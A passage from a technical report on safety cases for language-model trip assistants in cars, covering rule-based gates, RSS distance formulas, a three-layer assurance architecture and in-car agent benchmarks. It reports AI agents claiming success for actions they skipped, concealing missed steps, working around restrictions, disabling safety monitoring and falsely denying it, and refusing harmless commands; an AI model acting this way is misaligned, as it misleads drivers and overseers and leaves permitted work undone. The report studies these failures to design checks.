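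The safety check contains no AI and applies fixed rules on collisions, acceleration, road geometry and traffic law. The same proposal always gets the same result, so engineers can reproduce any decision. In the example car, such a check could enforce a minimum headway regardless of the assistant's goals.

However, a plan can be physically safe and still serve the wrong goal. Eslami and Yu describe how a distorted record of the user's preferences leads to a strategy the user never wanted, which passes the check because it breaks no safety rule. They analyse the risks and leave the design of a monitor that could detect such errors to future research.

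Their check is also stateless. It keeps no record of earlier events, so it cannot enforce a rule such as "set a new destination only after the driver has confirmed it". The system in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* does keep a record. It puts 25 deterministic checks between a language model and a simulated car's functions. One check blocks any destination identifier that has not appeared in an earlier tool result, which prevents the model from using a made-up identifier.

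Another part of the system predicts the car's state after the proposed actions. For example, a policy requires that when the air conditioning comes on, the car must close any window that is more than 20 per cent open. If the model proposes to turn on the air conditioning and open all the windows halfway, the software detects the violation before either action happens and lists the windows to close. The same technique could help with the trip assistant, which might choose a permitted road and a permitted driving style that are unsafe together.

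The design would need changes before it could protect vehicle control. A language model translates the written policy into rules, so the gate could consistently enforce a mistranslated rule. If one of the checks crashes, the system continues without it. After a limited number of revisions, the system makes one last correction and releases the result without checking it again. These last two choices are sensible in a benchmark, where a missing answer counts as a failure, but a gate for braking commands should block any command it cannot check.

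### Limits on motion

The last check applies to the car's movement. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance technology. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a collision, because no car can guarantee that others will never hit it. It is based on the legal duty of care and assumes that other drivers may make reasonable mistakes, but not every conceivable one.

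For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

*d* = max(0, *v*₂ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₂ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*₂) − *v*₁²/(2*b*₁))

Here *v*₁ is the speed of the car in front and *v*₂ the speed of the car behind. The front car may brake at up to *b*₁. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, during which it may still accelerate at up to *a*, and then brakes at *b*₂ or harder. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

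If the gap becomes shorter than *d*, the rear car must begin braking within the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the assumptions about braking hold. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes every RSS rule in this form, as a condition that the car can check instantly and a response that keeps it safe from then on.

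Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 and *b*₁ = 9 metres per second squared. If the rear car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, then *d* = 15 + 0.25 + 60.1 − 50, or about 25 metres. Weaker brakes or a wet road change this distance considerably.

| Braking of the rear car (*b*₂) | Minimum distance | One-second gap (30 m) | Two-second gap (60 m) |
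|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | Allowed | Allowed |
| 6 m/s² | 45 m | Too short | Allowed |
| 5 m/s² | 61 m | Too short | Just too short |

The assistant's one-second headway therefore satisfies RSS on a dry road with good brakes. The parameters determine whether the limit prevents the unwanted change, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them. Assuming that the car in front brakes very hard makes the rule safer but forces the car behind to leave gaps that disrupt traffic.

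The formula contains speeds, accelerations and a response time, but no destination, deadline or permission, so a car could keep a safe distance from every other vehicle and still drive to the wrong place.

Later work added goals to RSS. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) explains the notation {*A*} α {*B*} : *S*, which means that if condition *A* holds at the start, the manoeuvre α ends with goal *B* achieved, and safety condition *S* holds throughout. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) applies this goal-aware version to a car that must pull over at a set position. The subgoals are to adjust the speed to fit between two other vehicles, change lanes, and stop at the target. Engineers work backwards from the final stop to find the conditions each earlier step requires.

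Such a proof can show that the car will reach its target without a collision, but it takes the target as given. If the assistant misinterprets "pull over here" and supplies the wrong location, the proof shows only that the car will stop there safely.

### Three layers of guarantees

Each of these checks covers part of the problem. In a May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues propose a way to combine them. They divide the checks on a language-model agent into three layers, according to when the necessary information becomes available.

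| Layer | When it decides | What it can know | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the system observes the world | The request, the policies and the user's role | The plan is authorised, includes the user's conditions and breaks no policy |
| Operational | After observing the world, before acting | Also the sensor data and the ODD | The agent acts only in conditions where it may operate |
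| Functional | Continuously during motion | Also the actual movement and control commands | No collision occurs, forces stay within limits, and any violation triggers a correction or a safe stop |

In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and leave resting residents alone. The user layer rejects a plan that omits the water. The operational layer removes one room from the plan because it is closed for a medical procedure, and sets a lower speed for a badly lit corridor. The functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor. When furniture blocks the delivery point in another room, the functional layer reports the problem upwards so that the user layer can produce a new plan.

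Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract. If its assumption holds, its guarantee holds with a stated probability. The user layer assumes the request comes from an authorised person and guarantees an acceptable plan. The operational layer assumes an acceptable plan and guarantees suitable conditions, which the functional layer assumes.

The example car's safe distance illustrates the last link. Keeping 25 metres is enough only if the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared. The operational layer could guarantee a dry road, so that the functional layer could rely on that braking. If the operational layer wrongly classifies a wet road as dry, the functional layer may keep 25 metres where it needs 45, even though its calculation is correct.

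The layers also pass limits down the chain, and the strictest limit applies. If the user layer allows 110 km/h and the operational layer allows 80 km/h in heavy rain, the car may drive at up to 80 km/h.

### What the probabilities add up to

Suppose the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees in 98, 99 and 99.9 per cent of tasks. The simplest bound on the probability that all three hold is

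*p* ≥ 0.98 + 0.99 + 0.999 − 2 = 0.969

The worst-case and best-case limits don't assume that the layers fail independently. In the worst case, the failures all occur in different tasks, so they affect 2 + 1 + 0.1 = 3.1 per cent of tasks and leave 96.9 per cent without a failure. In the best case, the operational and functional layers fail only in tasks where the user layer also fails, which leaves 98 per cent without a failure. If the layers are independent, the figure is about 96.92 per cent.

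With more data, engineers can use the chain rule:

*p* = *p*(user) × *p*(operational, given user) × *p*(functional, given both)

The later layers may do better on plans that have passed the earlier checks. If they succeed in 99.5 and 99.95 per cent of such cases, the combined success rate is 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.9995, or about 0.975.

The paper gives two more formulas, and one of them is wrong. It adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together to the simplest bound, and presents the result as a better lower bound. But when all three layers fail in the same task, the formula adds that task back once too often, so the result is an *upper* bound. Suppose all three layers fail together in 0.1 per cent of tasks, and in all other tasks the functional layer works and the other two never fail together. The formula gives 0.972, but the true value is 0.971.

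The same problem appears in the paper's example, where the supposed lower bound of 0.830 exceeds the exact value of 0.826. The chain rule, which should also be exact, gives 0.857. The two exact values disagree because one calculation implies that the operational layer succeeds in about 92 per cent of the tasks that pass the user layer, while the other uses 94 per cent. The simplest bound and the chain rule are sound, but these example figures cannot serve as evidence for the architecture.

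### From tasks to hours

Vehicle safety targets are usually rates per hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and propose a target of one per billion hours for automated vehicles. A bound of 0.969 per task allows 31 failures in 1,000 tasks, or 31 in 1,000 hours if the driver makes one request an hour.

Many failures are harmless, which makes the comparison less alarming. For example, the assistant might book the wrong car park or refuse a reasonable request. The assistant would match the human rate if no more than one in 31,000 of its failures were fatal, and it would meet the stricter target if no more than one in 31 million were. Engineers would have to estimate the actual proportion of fatal failures separately, because the architecture does not provide it.

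The combined figure can also change very little when the most serious failures become much rarer. A failure of the functional layer may be a collision, and at 99.9 per cent the layer could fail once in 1,000 hours. Reducing that to once in ten million hours would raise the bound only from 0.969 to 0.970. A manufacturer would therefore need a separate hourly target for dangerous failures.

### Are three layers the minimum?

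Bensalem and colleagues claim that an adequate design needs at least three separately certified stages. They argue that a system must reject an unauthorised plan before it acts, because many physical actions are irreversible. It can check whether conditions are suitable only after it has sensor data, and it can observe its own motion only once it is moving. If designers merge two stages, the system either makes one of these decisions at the wrong time or still has both stages inside one larger component.

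The second possibility makes the claim very hard to disprove. If someone built a single component that performed all three checks well, Bensalem and colleagues would count it as three layers with hidden boundaries. They have a good practical reason to want visible boundaries, since an assessor can then test each layer separately, but this doesn't prove that other designs are unsafe.

The claim also assumes that the system can work out what the user means before it considers the world. This order works better for "visit three rooms before 15:00" than for "pull over here", because "here" has no meaning until the system knows where the car is. *Vision and Language* recommends using the visible scene to interpret a passenger's words. In a car, part of the user layer's work therefore has to wait for information that the architecture gives only to the operational layer.

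Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) calculates a worst-case distance before the motion begins, with parameters that still allow normal traffic. It is therefore a partial counterexample to Bensalem and colleagues, who reject safety limits calculated in advance as too conservative for practical use. RSS still needs the functional layer, because the car has to monitor the distance as it drives, but more of the safety argument can be made in advance than they suggest.

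Three layers may also be too few. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that messages between agents would need a further layer to trace each instruction back to an authorised person. The trip assistant would need this extra layer if it negotiated with a car park's booking agent.

No single check at one moment can cover everything. For example, a filter on the driver's words cannot detect a wet road, and a distance monitor cannot detect that the car is heading to the wrong airport.

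### Dependent data, shared failures, drift and delay

The paper reports no experiments, and Bensalem and colleagues list several obstacles to using the architecture. The first is that the probabilities are hard to estimate, because each step of a language-model agent depends on the conversation so far, and one early misunderstanding can affect the next twenty requests. If tasks were independent, about 3,000 error-free tasks would support the functional layer's figure of 99.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Statistical methods for dependent data exist, but none yet handles all the features of such agents. Combining the layers adds uncertainty, since engineers with 95 per cent confidence in each of three estimates can be sure of only 85 per cent confidence in all three together.

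Layers can also share a weakness. If the same language model writes the plan and checks it against the request, it may misread "pull over here" in the same way both times. Using different models helps only partly, because their training data overlaps heavily. The functional layer can avoid the problem by using a model of the car's motion that does not involve language. Shared failures do not invalidate the simplest bound if the three probabilities are correct, but a team that used the same model to judge its test results could overestimate those probabilities without noticing.

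Engineers have to estimate all the probabilities again after an update to the language model. Even without an update, the car may meet new conditions or the model may produce new kinds of plan. Bensalem and colleagues propose contracts that weaken gradually, so that a small departure from an assumption causes only a small loss in the guarantee. This could work for braking, where the safe distance grows from 25 to 34 metres if the available braking falls from 8 to 7 metres per second squared. It is much harder for language, because "pull over" and "pull out" differ by one word and nobody has a reliable measure of the distance between two meanings.

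Checks also take time. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* reports that its system needed 19.2 seconds per turn of conversation in tests, compared with 3.2 seconds for a simpler baseline. At 108 km/h, the car would travel 576 metres in 19.2 seconds and 96 metres in 3.2 seconds. The longer delay may be acceptable for booking a parking space but not for finding a place to stop. Bensalem and colleagues limit their proposal to agents that plan further ahead than the time the checks take. This covers most of what the trip assistant does but not emergency braking.

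They also point out that the architecture certifies safety and not usefulness. A layer that blocked every request would keep its guarantee perfectly.

### Why the layers do not match the standards

The functional, operational and user layers do not correspond one-to-one to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and goal checking. Bensalem and colleagues divide checks by when information arrives, whereas the standards divide harm by its cause, and any of the three causes can affect any layer. Despite the similar names, the functional layer deals with motion, while functional safety deals with malfunctions.

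| Layer | Malfunction | Functional insufficiency | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A memory fault changes the confirmed destination | Speech recognition confuses two place names in a noisy cabin | The assistant treats a flight time as permission to follow more closely |
| Operational | A broken wire makes a wet road appear dry | The camera cannot tell that the sun is too low for safe operation | The layer lets the assistant change the route without the driver's permission |
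| Functional | A flipped bit turns 80 km/h into 112 | The distance formula assumes better braking than the tyres can provide | The planner ranks clearing the road above waiting for a school bus |

The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) also relates SOTIF both to keeping an agent's actions within safe limits and to detecting when the agent has left its ODD, tasks that this report assigns to different layers. It lists the limited integration of formal verification with runtime monitoring among the gaps that recur in vehicles, power systems, computing and communication networks.

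A manufacturer that adopted the three layers would therefore need evidence about malfunctions, insufficiencies and goals for each layer. For the user layer, that includes ordinary ISO 26262 work on the memory that stores the destination, if a corrupted destination could endanger anyone.

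## Tests of language-model agents in vehicles

Checks on an agent's goals would have to catch the cases where a language model gets a request wrong. Researchers have begun to measure, mostly in simulation, how often this happens without such checks, while manufacturers are already putting language models into ordinary cars.

### What assistants in cars can do

Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have added ChatGPT-based features to their voice assistants, and BMW has announced similar capabilities for its own (Afroze and colleagues). Google has begun to deploy its Gemini model in cars that run Android Automotive, an operating system built into the vehicle (Ubergizmo, *Gemini AI Officially Rolls Out To Android Automotive*, 2026). In October, Google also brought its Personal Intelligence feature to Android Auto, which runs from the driver's phone. Cars with Google built in are due to get the feature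 in the coming months (Bonifacic, *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto*, 2026). General Motors started rolling out Gemini earlier in the year and plans to launch its own assistant alongside it before the end of 2026 (Walford, *GM to Build It's Own AI in-Dash Assistant*, 2026).

Afroze and colleagues list navigation, climate, media and cabin features as the functions that voice assistants commonly control. None of these steers or brakes the car, but navigation affects its motion indirectly. If motorway automation is following the route, a new destination can make the car take a different exit without the driver touching the wheel.

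An assistant that only answers questions can also matter for safety. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026) describes a competition to test an assistant, supplied by BMW, that answers questions about the vehicle manual. Competitors looked for cases in which it failed to pass on accurate safety information, for example when a driver asks how to switch on adaptive cruise control.

Direct control of vehicle motion by language models is further from production. Feakins and colleagues describe the published research on it as mainly exploratory, but add that manufacturers have indicated they intend to integrate language models into automated driving.

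### Thirty spoken commands

Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system that is part of this exploratory work. They made small changes so that it could run different language models and record delays. They tested four models on the same 30 commands, ten each for a motorway, a junction and a car park. Someone spoke each command into a laptop microphone.

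The team compared each model's choice of vehicle command with that of a simple program that looks for keywords.

| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Agreement with keyword program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 (70.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 (60.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model alone) | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |

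At 108 km/h, a car travels 55 metres during the shortest mean delay and more than 3 kilometres during the longest single delay. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models which reason at length before answering are unsuitable for cars. This is right for steering and braking but too broad as a general rule, since a driver could wait 17 seconds for a parking reservation.

The agreement figures are harder to interpret because the keyword program does not reliably choose the right action. It responds to "Please speed up" with a lane change to the left. All four models did the same and scored a match, although the driver had not asked to change lanes. When the driver said "The front vehicle is weird", the program changed lanes to the right. GPT-5.2 adjusted the speed instead, which counted as a disagreement but may have been more cautious. Feakins and colleagues therefore present the figures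 as a measure of consistency, not correctness.

With only 30 commands, the ranking of the models is also uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 39 to 73 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 52 to 83 per cent for GPT-5.2. The models received different text because the team spoke the commands afresh for each one and the transcriptions differed. The average transcription error ranged from 9 per cent of the words spoken in the Gemini run to 17 per cent in the GPT-5.2 run.

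Some of the worst results began with transcription errors. When the spoken instruction was "Slow down and move to the right lane", Claude Opus 4.5 received an empty transcript and chose to change lanes to the left. In the GPT-5.2 run, the speech recognition program turned an English sentence about leaving after an event into Welsh, and the model still issued a command. A check that rejected empty or implausible transcripts would have stopped both commands without having to assess goals.

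Feakins and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do, so a small sample is enough. Their results do not describe the best models of late 2026, which include successors such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

### Was the refusal a goal error?

In the junction setting, the driver said, "Stop here please." GPT-3.5 Turbo replied, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The other three models chose the stop command.

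Feakins and colleagues treat the refusal as a failure of value alignment. AI companies train general-purpose models to decline some requests, and a model can decline harmless ones as a side effect. If that happened here, the model resolved a conflict between goals badly, because it put avoiding a doubtful request ahead of stopping the car.

However, the refusal fits better as a performance insufficiency. The output should clearly have been "stop", whatever the driver's private intentions, so engineers could find this error with a list of labelled commands, much as they find missed trucks with labelled images. One refusal is also weak evidence about a model's goals. If the model refused only where stopping looked dangerous, such as in the middle of a junction, that would suggest a ranking of priorities, perhaps a defensible one. If small changes of wording changed whether it refused, unreliable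 output would be the better explanation. The published results give only one response per model to this command, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In both cases, the most urgent remedy is to ensure that the software receiving the model's answer detects when it is a sentence instead of a command, and responds safely. For example, it could immediately alert the driver that the car has not accepted the request, so that the driver can brake.

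Training a model to refuse less would not be enough, because it might then approve requests that it should not. Afroze and colleagues measured both wrong refusals and wrong approvals on 202 written scenarios. The model should have carried out the request in 41 of them and done something else, such as refuse or ask for confirmation, in the other 161. With only general safety advice, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, approved none of the 161 but also refused all 41 acceptable requests. With detailed rules, it refused 17 of the 41 and wrongly approved 6 of the 161.

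The larger models did much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose the reference decision in 180 scenarios and wrongly approved 3 requests, while GPT-4o and Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly approved 2 each. All three models recognised all 16 emergencies. They did less well on the 20 requests that the driver should carry out by hand, such as turning off lane assist at motorway speed, getting between 13 and 17 right. Each model received an accurate transcript and the speaker's role, so speech recognition errors would add to the errors counted here.

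### CAR-bench

A driver's request often takes several steps and some conversation. In *CAR-bench*, Kirmayr and Stappen, who work at BMW, and André (2026) built a simulated car to test how language-model assistants handle such requests. The assistant has 58 tools, for example to set the fan speed, plan a route or send an e-mail, and must follow 19 rules. One rule forbids using high beams and fog lights together, and another requires the assistant to check the weather before it opens the sunroof. A second language model plays the driver.

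The original set had 240 tasks of three types:

- In 100 base tasks, the assistant has what it needs and must reach the right final state without breaking a rule.
- In 90 hallucination tasks, the researchers have removed a tool, a setting or a piece of information, and the assistant must admit that it cannot do what the driver asks.
- In 50 disambiguation tasks, the request is unclear. The assistant must look for the answer in sources such as the driver's stored preferences, and ask the driver only if it finds none.

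The public set has since grown to 254 tasks, according to *Policy as Code* (2026). In the base and disambiguation tasks, a wrong action counts as a failure even if the assistant later corrects it, because a window that opens unexpectedly can distract a driver.

Kirmayr and colleagues ran each task several times and used two main scores. Pass@3 is the share of tasks the assistant solves at least once in three attempts, and Pass^3 is the share it solves in all three. Pass^3 matters more in a car because a driver will not make a request three times and pick the best result.

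| Model | Base | Hallucination | Disambiguation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66% | 60% | 36% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 57% | 42% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 52% | 38% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 31% | 22% | 37% |

The table gives Pass^3. On the disambiguation tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 46 per cent of single attempts. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, its Pass^3 would have been about 10 per cent (0.46³) and its Pass@3 about 84 per cent. The actual figures were 36 and 68 per cent. GPT-5 therefore solved about a third of the tasks in all three attempts, a third in one or two, and a third in none. Engineers can look for a systematic cause in the tasks it never solved. The tasks it solved only sometimes are a bigger problem for testing, because one successful run is poor evidence that the next will succeed.

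When a tool was missing, GPT-4.1 often reported success for an action it had not carried out. This accounted for about 40 per cent of the failures that Kirmayr and colleagues analysed for that model. GPT-5 did this less, but in about 70 per cent of its analysed failures it concealed that it had skipped a step, such as a weather check it could not perform. When requests were unclear, about 90 per cent of GPT-5's failures came from acting before it had gathered the available information.

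Kirmayr and colleagues describe a tension between completing a request and complying with the rules. The same model would follow a rule in one attempt and ignore it in the next, so it could apply the rule, but not reliably. They suggest that training rewards plausible completion more than admitting failure. This can be described as a goal error in which the assistant ranks finishing the task too high, although an unreliable memory for rules would produce some of the same results.

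Kirmayr and colleagues inspected five attempts by GPT-5 at every task and found that the simulated driver also caused some failures. Its errors alone lowered the share of tasks solved in all five attempts by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the task type. Correcting for these errors would raise the scores, but not close to 100 per cent.

Slow responses were another obstacle. GPT-5 took 22.7 seconds per call, and one request may need several calls. Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning took 1.1 seconds per call but solved only 48 per cent of the base tasks consistently.

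### Results with newer models

Newer models have brought only modest gains on their own. The CAR-bench website lists Claude Opus 4.6 at an average Pass^3 of 58 per cent. *TRACE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 59.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 62.8 per cent for GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5 consistently solved only 39 per cent of the disambiguation tasks.

Wu and colleagues improved these results without retraining the models. Their system compares successful and failed conversations, turns the differences into written guidance, and gives the model the relevant parts at each turn. In one example, a driver has a fogged windscreen. The rules require the fan to run at level 2 during defrosting, but the fan is off and the model has no control for it. Without the guidance, GPT-5.5 switched on the defroster and told the driver that it was working. It explained that it could not control the fan when it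 had the guidance. The honest answer is safer because the driver can use the manual control or stop, instead of waiting for a windscreen that may not clear.

With this guidance, GPT-5.5's average rose to 94.5 per cent, but Wu and colleagues had refined the guidance on the same tasks. A competition with 30 hidden tasks was a fairer test. There, the guidance raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 50 to 70 per cent, or from 15 tasks to 21, but the assistant still failed at least once on each of the other 9.

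*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* reports results from the same competition for a system that combines 25 fixed checks with Claude Opus 4.8. The system solved 16 tasks in all three attempts, one more than the organisers' baseline. The baseline's scores are identical to those Wu and colleagues give for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the comparison appears to be between two different models and reveals little about the effect of the checks. The system solved 24 tasks at least once, which suggests that the checks caught many errors but did not make the model's proposals consistent.

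### Planning a whole day

The test closest to the trip assistant is *DynaDrive-Bench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, November 2026), which gave eight language models a simulated day of errands and appointments. The agent decides when to leave, which route to take, and where to park and refuel or charge, but it does not steer or brake. Traffic jams, crashes, full car parks and new requests from the user can disrupt its plans. A day counts as complete if everyone gets home, all the errands are done, and the car has enough energy for the next day's commute.

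GPT-6 Sol completed 143 of 144 days and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 134, but they scored only 51 and 38 out of 100 for the quality of those days. Hu and colleagues convert time, lateness and money into equivalent minutes of driving, then compare the total with that of a very good plan made by a program that was given the day's events in advance. The score halves for every 10 per cent by which the total exceeds that plan's. The Claude models lost points because they set off as early as possible, which left the user waiting about an hour before fixed appointments.

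For six of the eight agents, the most common failure was leaving too little energy for the next day, even though the commute was in the request. A one-sentence reminder cut these failures by 40 to 68 per cent. The agents had the information but did not keep track of that part of the goal, so a check that repeats unmet conditions before the final drive home could be useful and easy to add.

Leaving early is less clearly an error. The score weights a minute of waiting at the door at 1.5 and a minute of lateness at 2.4, so arriving 16 minutes early lowers the score as much as arriving 10 minutes late. Hu and colleagues took these weights from transport research but did not give them to the agents, and a nervous patient on the way to hospital might prefer to wait. Letting the agents preview their plans in a simulated copy of the city raised Opus 5.5's score from 38 to 63, while the share of appointments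 it reached on time fell from 95 to 77 per cent. Which plans are better depends on what the user wanted.

The score also has no term for crash risk. If the simulator offered a shorter headway, an agent could choose it to save time and gain points, so a high score is not evidence that the agent ranks safety correctly.

### Do driving models act as they explain?

Some models that directly drive the car produce both a planned path and an explanation, such as "slow down for the red traffic light". If the explanation reliably matched the motion, other software could use it to check the model's goal.

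Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 pairs of explanations and planned paths from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia. They judged 50 of the explanations unreliable, usually because they described something that was not in the scene, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the planned path. In one case the explanation described a lane change, but the planned path turned left into the kerb.

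Paths that did not match the model's explanation were more often unsafe (7 of 26) than paths that did (2 of 74). Yu, Feng and Elbaum also built an automatic monitor that compares the explanation with the path and the lane markings on a map. It flagged most of the unsafe mismatches but produced many false alarms, and it cannot detect a dangerous path that the model describes accurately. The researchers chose the 150 scenes to cover many situations, so the rates do not apply to ordinary driving.

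A path can match an explanation without depending on it. To test for dependence, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, changed the explanations of four driving models before the models produced their paths. For example, they replaced a statement that the car should stop for a pedestrian with one that the road was clear. Because any change of wording might move the path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

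Δ = *d*(changed meaning) − *d*(paraphrase)

Here *d* is the distance between the new path and the original one. The changes in meaning moved the paths much less than blanking the cameras did. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the explanations are only weakly connected to the driving.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum cite less negative evidence from an earlier study, VLADriveBench, which found that Alpamayo 1.5's explanations do influence its actions, while those of another model, ORION, do not. Both findings on Alpamayo can be true, since an explanation may have some influence but far less than the camera images. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) argues that agreement between explanation and action is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

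A goal check that reads only a driving model's explanation could therefore approve one manoeuvre while the car performs another. The trip assistant is easier to check because it acts through tool calls, so software can read the destination or headway directly from the call instead of relying on the assistant's description.

### Agents outside vehicles

In October 2026, two AI companies reported that their agents had gone past restrictions while working on assigned tasks. Anthropic, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, described unintended actions by Claude on real websites, in most cases because it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI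 says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. This tendency to put the task above a restriction is relevant to cars because simulated assistants showed a milder form of it in CAR-bench. The false denial is a reason to check an assistant's actions against vehicle logs instead of its own reports, and to keep the permission software where the assistant cannot change it. The two companies' findings do not show how often car assistants would behave this way, because the agents had different tasks and tools. An assistant limited to a fixed list of vehicle functions has fewer ways around a restriction than one that can browse the web or run code. Connecting it to more services reduces that advantage and increases its exposure to hidden instructions like those on the parking page, which can hijack an agent with tools, as Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*.

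## One safety case for an agentic feature, and where it falls short

Before selling the example car with its trip assistant, the manufacturer would have to combine the evidence about malfunctions, insufficiencies and goals in one safety case. Suppose the assistant has three tools, which set the route, select the driving style and make bookings, but it cannot steer or brake. The safety case must address the three problems from the trip to the airport: the corrupted speed command, the truck in low sun and the shortened headway.

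### One entry for each layer

A fault that turns 80 km/h into 112 could make a car drive far too fast through roadworks. The car could kill a road worker, so the engineers choose S3. They estimate that cars of this type spend between 1 and 10 per cent of their driving time in roadworks, which gives E3, and they choose C3 because the driver may be answering e-mail. The sum is 9, so the hazardous event has ASIL C. The safety goal is "the car shall not exceed the commanded speed by more than 5 km/h". The assistant shares a computer with the speed controller. If the assistant's program could overwrite the controller's memory, the engineers would have to develop the language model to ASIL C too, which is not realistic for a model that another company trained.

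The triggering condition is low winter sun behind a stopped truck. The acceptance criterion is at most one collision with a stopped vehicle in ten million driving hours. If low sun again accounts for one driving hour in 10,000, and all these collisions happen in low sun, the criterion allows one collision per 1,000 hours of low sun. Engineers would need 3,000 hours of driving in low sun without such a collision to support that rate.

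The assistant can invalidate this calculation without affecting the camera, because the evidence for the perception system depends on where the assistant sends the car. On winter afternoons it might choose a fast motorway that runs south-west, straight into the sun. If that raises the share of driving in low sun to one hour in 2,000, the criterion allows only one collision in 5,000 hours of low sun, and the engineers need 15,000 clean hours instead of 3,000.

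The goal error is that the assistant treats a flight time as permission to follow the vehicle ahead more closely. The check is a gate between the assistant and the motorway automation. The gate rejects any driving style with a headway below two seconds and accepts a new destination only after the driver has confirmed it.

### The claims and their evidence

The top-level claim is that the assistant adds no unreasonable risk when the motorway automation is driving within its ODD. In the table, "supported" means engineers have an accepted way to produce the evidence, "partly supported" means the evidence also depends on an unconfirmed assumption, and "unsupported" means there is no accepted way to produce the evidence.

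| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The speed controller meets its ASIL C safety goal | Deliberately corrupted commands, hardware analysis, audits | Supported |
| The assistant's program cannot disturb the speed controller | Tests of memory protection and timing | Supported |
| The car meets the acceptance criterion in low sun | 3,000 hours in low sun without a collision | Partly supported: assumes the assistant does not choose sunnier routes |
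| No driving style shortens the headway below two seconds | Tests of every style at the gate | Supported |
| The car accepts a new destination only after the driver confirms it | Tests of the rule, vehicle logs | Supported |
| The confirmed destination is the one the driver meant | Trials with drivers, records of corrections | Partly supported: drivers may confirm without listening |
| Where no fixed limit applies, the assistant puts safety before punctuality | Benchmark scores, attempts to provoke bad plans | Unsupported |
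| The evidence still holds after the language model changes | Repeated tests | Partly supported: assumes old requests resemble new ones |

The top-level claim fails because one of its supporting claims has no accepted evidence. For example, the assistant could remove a rest stop from the route to save eleven minutes. This breaks none of the fixed limits, but the driver may then be too tired to take over when the motorway automation reaches the end of its ODD.

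The manufacturer could defend a narrower claim, that no request can make the car follow too closely or change its destination without confirmation. An assessor could accept that claim today, but it would not establish that the assistant's plans are good.

Engineers can also record in the safety case itself what might be wrong with it. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method in which engineers add counterarguments, called defeaters, next to the claims they threaten. The engineers must answer each defeater or accept it openly as a remaining risk. This is useful because, as Chen and colleagues note, teams sometimes write a safety argument to document decisions they have already made. The assistant's choice of sunnier roads is a defeater for the claim about low sun.

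### Comparison with the York argument

Feakins and colleagues diagrammed a similar argument for a language model that controls driving. The diagram starts with a claim about the feature in its vehicle and traces one hazardous event, delayed steering, to two possible causes, value misalignment and latency. Value misalignment has branches on model selection, evaluation and guardrails.

Feakins and colleagues marked several branches of their safety case as incomplete. The branch on guardrails still lacks a workable safety monitor. The branches on evaluation and latency are incomplete because the models made errors and had long delays in the Talk2Drive tests.

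The trip assistant's case is stronger on monitoring and latency because it relies less on the model. The motorway automation keeps driving while the assistant processes a request, so a delay of several seconds does little harm. The gate compares a headway with a limit, which requires no judgement about values. If the manufacturer later let the assistant stop the car, the case would also need a claim about latency.

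Neither argument completes the branch on evaluation. The York argument also starts from a hazardous event, so it would include a trip to the wrong airport only if the detour endangered someone. The trip assistant's case includes a claim about the destination, but its evidence is incomplete.

### Tasks composed after release

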